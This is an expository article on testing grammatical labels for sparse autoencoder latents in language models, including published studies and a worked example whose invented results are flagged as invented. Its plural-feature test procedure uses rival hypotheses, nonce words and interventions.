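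A model that writes Expr has to keep track of how many expressions are still missing. Two are missing after an operator that takes two numbers, and one is missing after the first number. Menon and colleagues found a latent that was active exactly when one expression was missing. In the English model, they found one that was active only on adjectives, and others for the remaining parts of speech.

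They then held the Expr latent at its maximum, at zero or at the negative of its maximum while the model completed a sequence. If the model used this latent as a counter, it should have stopped too early or too late. It still wrote the right number of expressions:

| Expressions needed | Written at the negative extreme | Written at zero | Written at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
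| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Forcing the adjective latent had essentially no effect either. The mix of parts of speech in the output and the share of grammatical sentences stayed the same.

In this experiment the labels correctly described the text, and "adjective" was a category in the grammar that produced it. But it would have been wrong to conclude that the model's output depended on the latent. The result shows that a latent can seem to match a category perfectly and still have no effect on the output by itself. It doesn't show that the model has no counter or no category of adjectives, because other latents may carry the same information.

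The latents also depended on how Menon and colleagues trained the SAE. TopK SAEs produced interpretable latents in every language, while SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of latent values consistently did not. When the English model ran on a TopK SAE's reconstructions, 92% of its sentences were still valid, compared with 0.3% for the penalty version with otherwise similar settings. An analyst who had tried only the penalty version might have concluded that the model did not represent parts of speech.

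### Fillers and roles

Even a latent that affects the output may owe its form to how an SAE divides up an activation, which it treats as a sum of separate concepts. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start instead from a structure in which the model combines each word (the filler) with its position in the sentence (the role).

In a small example, let "dog" be (1, 2) and "cat" be (3, 1). A plain sum gives (4, 3) for both "the dog sees the cat" and "the cat sees the dog". Now let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1), and multiply each filler by its role before adding. For "the dog sees the cat", this gives

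$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is the subject and the second is the object. Swapping the nouns swaps the columns, so the two sentences now differ.

Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to six models' activations for sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They calculated the weights of an SAE directly from the fitted structure, with one latent for each pairing of a word and a role, such as "linguist as subject". The calculated SAEs captured 96% of the variation in the activations on average. Their latents distinguished sentences with a given pairing from those without it 95% to 100% of the time, about as well as SAEs trained with the correct pairings. Ordinary TopK SAEs, trained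 without the pairings, did so 73% to 98% of the time.

On this account, an SAE's latents are products of simpler parts. If a model had one representation of plural and combined it with different roles, an SAE could contain one latent for plural subjects and another for plural objects. An analyst who counted latents would report two plural features and miss the part they share. Splitting and absorption can produce similar errors, but here the error comes from the structure of the model's activations.

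The evidence for this structure goes beyond SAEs. Zhang and McCoy also used it to calculate activations for a different subject and inserted them into three language models. This affected the answers almost exactly as copying real activations did, with correlations above 0.999.

However, Zhang and McCoy chose the fillers and roles themselves, and every sentence they used to fit the structure had the same form, with the subject as the first noun and the object as the second. Roles called "first noun" and "second noun" would have fitted those activations equally well, so the grammatical names are a projection by the definition above. The sentences also can't test number agreement, because "will" has the same form after singular and plural subjects.

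### The case for starting from a theory

Zhang and McCoy recommend starting with a hypothesis about the model's structure and deriving what different methods should find. This is nearly the opposite of another possible response to these problems, which is to avoid grammatical terms until they are needed to describe the data. Their argument is strong because an analyst with no prior category can always rewrite the label to fit whatever a latent does, so nothing counts as a mistake. If the analyst starts with a prediction about grammatical number, it can fail on a word like "scissors".

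*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) shows how specific such predictions can be. It uses probes trained on Universal Dependencies (UD) trees to test a Minimalist account, a generative theory in which speakers build sentences in stages called phases. In every model, the effect it measured within clauses was negative at most layers for finite clauses (such as "that she left") and positive at most layers for infinitival ones (such as "her to leave"). How well the probes recover trees overall would not obviously explain the opposite signs. Because the study tests one theory with probes built on another, the annotation is also less likely to guarantee the result.

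The argument works best for labels and for Menon and colleagues' formal languages. An analyst who states a label's consequences before looking at new text can't adjust the label afterwards. The Expr latent's failure to change anything is informative only because Menon and colleagues knew what a counter should do.

When researchers annotate data, a prior theory helps only if they test its rival in the same way. Kulmizev and colleagues' comparison was informative because they trained the same probe on both schemes, though the height of the trees complicated the results. Haspelmath's dispute with generative linguists about categories across languages would need a similar comparison, since a probe trained only on one side's categories can't show that the other side is wrong.

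A theory of grammar doesn't help an analyst choose which kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE) to use, because it doesn't predict whether a model represents grammatical categories on opposite sides of a boundary or around a circle. The analyst needs a separate hypothesis about that geometry, or needs to try several kinds of SAE.

Random networks are also a problem for analysts who start from a theory. An analyst using the category "plural noun" can correctly predict which words a set of single-token latents will cover, even if the model has learned nothing. To show learning, the analyst has to predict something a random network can't do, such as choosing "are" after an unfamiliar plural. Even intervening on the model isn't enough if the map between the theory and the model's activations is unrestricted, since such maps have made random networks appear to follow an algorithm.

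Both sides already have a theory of fillers and roles, so the remaining task is to find sentences for which their predictions differ. In "near the linguist, the student will wait", the subject is the second noun. A representation fitted to subjects in ordinary sentences should identify "student" if the model combines words with grammatical roles, and "linguist" if it combines them with positions.

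## A test of a plural feature, worked through

An analyst can test a label for a plural latent in the same way, by finding words for which rival labels lead to different predictions. This example uses an invented latent in the middle layers of an English language model. It is active on "dogs", "tables" and "houses", so an analyst has labelled it "plural noun". All its results are also invented, but the facts about English and the published studies are real.

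### Five rival explanations

At least five hypotheses would explain why this latent is active on those three words:

1. It responds to a memorised list of frequent words, most of which happen to be plural.
2. It responds to a final -s.
3. It responds to the idea of more than one thing.
4. It responds when the model is about to write a plural verb.
5. It responds to grammatical plural.

The second hypothesis is a serious possibility even for published latents. Solinsky and Pakhomov list the tokens that most strongly activate we:1173, their latent for plural objects. They all end in -s, from "balloons" to "pulses", so the list can't show whether the latent responds to plurality or to spelling. The list for another of their plural latents, we:365, includes the surname "Davies", which ends in -s but isn't a plural.

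For the fifth hypothesis, a noun is grammatically plural if it is in a form that goes with "these" and not "this", whatever it refers to and whichever verb follows. "Scissors" is therefore plural and "news" is not. "Sheep" can be either, depending on the context.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for twelve items. The analyst reads the latent's value at the last word of each item. For the first hypothesis, suppose the memorised list includes "children", "houses" and "dollars" but none of the other words.

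| Item | Frequent words | Final -s | Several things | Coming plural verb | Grammatical plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the children | on | off | on | on | on |
| the news | off | on | off | off | off |
| the scissors (one pair) | off | on | off | on | on |
| two sheep | off | off | on | on | on |
| the furniture | off | off | on | off | off |
| the two houses | on | on | on | on | on |
| the museum now houses | on | on | off | off | off |
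| the cat and the dog | off | off | on | on | off |
| ten dollars (is enough) | on | on | off | off | on |
| the committee (British) | off | off | on | weak | off |
| the key to the cabinets | off | on | on | off | on |
| those two blickets | off | on | on | on | on |

Anything that determines the prediction has to come before the last word, because the model processes text from left to right. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that after "The city", the word "houses" can be a verb (if "ten thousand people" follows) or a plural noun (if "are smaller" follows). Such sentences wouldn't work here because they are identical through "houses", so the activations at that word are identical too. "The two houses" and "the museum now houses" avoid this problem. The latent must also come from a layer after the model has combined information from different words, because a latent in the embeddings has the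 same value for "sheep" in "one sheep" and "two sheep".

Several rows can include more than one word. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Singular and Plural Nouns* lists "politics" and "measles", along with "news", as words that look plural but take a singular verb. Huddleston (1984), in *Nouns and noun phrases*, gives "equipment" and "furniture" as nouns without a plural, and "alms" and "remains" as nouns without a singular.

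Sums of money can take a singular or a plural verb. Lund University's *Sums of money and periods of time* (2021) recommends "Ten dollars is a high price to pay", because the speaker means a single sum. That is why the table has "off" under "several things". But Baker (2009), in a mailing-list post, describes someone who came to town with forty silver dollars and could now say "ten dollars are all I have left". So the test sentence must make clear that the ten dollars are a price.

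The prediction for "committee" is the least certain. In *Number Agreement in British and American English* (2006), Bock, Cutler and colleagues asked speakers to complete phrases such as "The army" with a form of "be". British speakers used a plural verb after such collective nouns about 20% of the time, and Americans 2%. In financial writing, the rates were 26% and 7%. Plural pronouns, such as "they" for a committee, were about equally common in British and American English (42% and 38%). Bock and colleagues conclude that British and American speakers are equally sensitive to whether a group is one thing or many, but probably store different grammatical values for some collective nouns.

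A latent for several things should therefore respond to "committee" equally in British and American text, whereas a latent for an upcoming plural verb should be somewhat more active in British text. By the definition above, the noun is singular in both, since British speakers don't say "these committee". An analyst who defined number by the verb would have to predict some activity in British text. Checking which verbs the model produces after each item would also help, because if it never produces "the committee are", even in British text, that row can't test the fourth hypothesis.

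### The procedure

1. **Fix the definition and the failing result.** The analyst writes down the definition, the table and the thresholds before looking at any results. In this example, a row counts as "on" if the latent is active in at least 75% of cases and "off" if it is active in at most 25%. Anything in between is undecided. A label fails if any row clearly contradicts it. This step eliminates none of the five hypotheses, but it stops the analyst from rescuing one by redefining "plural" after seeing the result for "scissors".

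2. **Hold out whole words.** If the analyst chose the latent partly because it was active on "tables", a new sentence about tables is hardly a new test. Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *MORFES*, use each word in only one of the 500 items in their test of Greek inflection. Held-out words can eliminate a list that contains only the words the analyst started with, but not a longer list of frequent words.

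3. **Match frequency.** Frequency effects alone don't separate storage from composition, but they can show how long a memorised list would have to be. Perros and colleagues use the Zipf scale, on which 3 means one occurrence per million words and 4 means ten. They prefer words at 3 or below and avoid those at 4 or above. The plural test needs both common and rare plurals, with equally common and rare singulars for comparison. If the latent is as active on rare plurals as on common ones, the frequent-words hypothesis is in trouble.

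4. **Test nonce words.** A latent that is active on "blickets" can't be relying on a list of known words. But a model often splits an invented word into pieces, and the last piece may be a separate "s", so the ending can be easier to detect than in "dogs". The analyst therefore also needs invented singulars that end in -s, as in "one flennis", to test the second hypothesis. Perros and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes replace an invented word's inflection with that of a frequent real word, so the invented nouns shouldn't closely resemble real ones. Phrases such as "two heavy" would reveal a latent that responds to any word after "two".

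5. **Intervene within the natural range.** The analyst swaps the latent's values between "The dog" and "The dogs" and measures the change in the verb. A latent can promote plural verbs when forced to a high value even if the model doesn't use it for that agreement. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a reason to test several candidates. Removing the latent most strongly associated with one task barely changed the probability of the answer, "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. If a swap has no effect on the verb, this counts most directly against the fourth hypothesis, though another latent could be compensating. The other four could still describe when the latent is active.

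6. **Measure side effects.** This step can separate grammatical plural from the idea of several things. "The scissors" can refer to one pair, so lowering a purely grammatical latent there should make "is" more likely without changing the number of objects in the rest of the text. If the latent represents several things, it should already be off for one pair. Raising it should then make words such as "both" more likely.

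7. **Try other constructions.** Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia uses one of its latents for plural verbs only when other words separate the subject from the verb. A test with adjacent subjects and verbs would have missed it. Questions such as "The dogs barked, didn't they?" are also useful, because "barked" and "didn't" are the same for singular and plural subjects. A latent for a coming plural verb has no reason to affect "they", whereas a latent for grammatical plural might.

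8. **Score the rival labels on the same data.** A label can do well simply because most items are easy. Scoring all five on the same items can eliminate any label that does no better than a rival, or at least show that the data don't favour it.

9. **Repeat on an untrained model and a second SAE.** SAEs find interpretable latents in random networks too, so the untrained copy shows how well the best latent can score without any learning. Good reconstruction is no substitute for this check. Solinsky and Pakhomov's SAEs explained about the same share of the variation in trained and untrained Pythia. The comparison can't choose among the five hypotheses, but it can show that the procedure favours grammatical plural even when the model has learned nothing. A second SAE tests whether the result depends on one dictionary.

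A latent may fail to reappear in the second SAE for reasons unrelated to grammar. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starts. Of the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, 47 on average had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. Most of the variation in the activations lay along a single direction, which each SAE rebuilt from a different set of latents. Removing that direction before training raised the share of top latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. An analyst whose plural latent disappears should try this correction before concluding that the latent was an accident.

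### An invented set of results

Suppose the analyst tests the latent on ten cases per row, using different words where English has enough of them, and in several sentences each. These are the invented results:

| Item | Share of cases in which the latent is active | Hypotheses contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| the children | 96% | final -s |
| the news | 8% | final -s |
| the scissors (one pair) | 45% | undecided |
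| two sheep | 80% | frequent words, final -s |
| the furniture | 12% | several things |
| the two houses | 98% | none |
| the museum now houses | 20% | frequent words, final -s |
| the cat and the dog | 6% | several things, coming plural verb |
| ten dollars (is enough) | 90% | several things, coming plural verb |
| the committee (British) | 4% | several things |
| the key to the cabinets | 94% | frequent words, coming plural verb |
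| those two blickets | 82% | frequent words |

To compare the hypotheses, let $a_i$ be the share of cases in row $i$ in which the latent is active, and let $p_i$ be the predicted share. The prediction is 1 for "on", 0 for "off" and 0.2 for "weak", the approximate share of plural verbs that Bock and colleagues' British speakers used. The score is

$$S = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12}\big(1 - |a_i - p_i|\big)$$

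For "furniture", $a_i$ is 0.12, so that row contributes 0.12 to the sum for "several things" and 0.88 to the sum for "grammatical plural". The full scores are:

| Hypothesis | Score | Rows that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent words | 64% | 4 |
| Final -s | 62% | 4 |
| Several things | 59% | 4 |
| Coming plural verb | 64% | 3 |
| Grammatical plural | 86% | 0 |

Grammatical plural is clearly the best of the five labels. An average score alone is not enough to judge a label, because it can hide large errors. The frequent-words hypothesis averages 64% but is badly wrong on four rows, including the invented nouns.

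The analyst then swaps the latent's natural values between singular and plural sentences. The effect is the fraction of the way that the output moves towards the other sentence's output:

| Output | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Verb directly after the subject | 0.41 |
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | 0.38 |
| Verb after a relative clause | 0.35 |
| Pronoun in a question such as "didn't they?" | 0.04 |

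Equally large changes to random latents have effects of at most 0.04. The swap leaves verb tense and the choice of verb almost unchanged. In a second SAE, the closest latent scores 84% and has similar effects on the verb. In an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the model, the best latent scores 63%, and swapping its values has no consistent effect.

Plural-only nouns such as "scissors" and "trousers" activate the latent in 45% of cases, a mixed result. If the latent is either always on or always off for each of the ten words, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so the true share could easily be a quarter or three quarters. Testing more sentences with the same ten words would not narrow that range much.

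Huddleston and Pullum (2005), in *Notes on the Exercises to Chapter 5*, give an example that suggests a follow-up test. "Trunks" can refer to one pair of swimming shorts or to the trunks of several elephants. Both uses have the same spelling, word frequency and grammatical number, but they refer to different numbers of things. Suppose the latent is active on 95% of the elephant uses and 50% of the swimming uses. Meaning must then affect it, but the difference could come from the number of things or from the topic. Another possibility is absorption, where a latent for clothing carries the plural information for "trunks".

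A weaker response to plural-only nouns would have a parallel in people. Bock and colleagues describe earlier work on errors in which a verb agrees with a nearby noun instead of its subject, as in "the quality of the talks were". Nouns with no singular, such as "tweezers", caused fewer of these errors than ordinary plurals. The latent could therefore respond more weakly to "scissors" and still be related to grammar.

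The other problem is that this latent has no detectable effect on "they". A state that implemented grammatical number should affect "they" as well as "are". The model may use another latent for pronouns, or it may read number again from the original noun.

At most, these results show that the latent encodes grammatical plural on ordinary nouns, including invented ones, and that the model uses it to choose verbs in the three constructions tested. They do not show that the latent covers plural-only nouns or that it implements grammatical number. "Plural noun, used for verb agreement" would be a fair short label if the analyst also reported the exceptions.

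### Cost

The twelve rows need only a few hundred short prompts, which take almost no time to run. Writing good prompts takes longer. Perros and colleagues had a language model help draft their 500 items, but a native-speaking linguist reviewed, corrected and verified every one. English has few words like "news", so some rows will always have a small sample.

Training extra SAEs takes the most compute. Delisle and Tan trained each SAE for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations, or about 82 million activations. This is about a hundredth of the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used, so a second SAE need not take much compute for a small model. It would take more for a large one, and a shorter training run may produce a worse dictionary.

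No one could do all this for every latent in a dictionary of 32,768. A sensible compromise is to run the prediction table first, since it can eliminate most wrong labels with little effort, and to use the interventions and extra SAEs only for latents that support a published claim. An analyst who only wants to search for plural nouns in text may not need the interventions.

### When no label wins

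Suppose instead that the latent had been active on "children", "scissors" and "furniture" but not on "two sheep" or "blickets". Each of the five hypotheses would then have failed on at least one row. The analyst could reasonably propose a sixth label that fits all the results, such as "familiar noun for a set of objects or people", but the same results can't also confirm it. The analyst would need to test it on new words and list the results that would count against it.

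The problem may also be that the analyst chose the wrong unit. Several latents may mark plurals together, in which case the analyst can test them as a group, again on new words. If different SAEs divide the group differently, it may be better to look for a direction in the activations by swapping values between singular and plural sentences. The analyst would then test that direction with the same twelve rows.

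If none of this works, the analyst can report the latent by its number and publish the table of results without a grammatical label. This is less convenient for readers, but a wrong label is worse, because later researchers may select the latent by its label and build on a category it doesn't track. If swapping the latent's values reliably changes "is" to "are", researchers can still study that effect before they know which description of the latent is correct.
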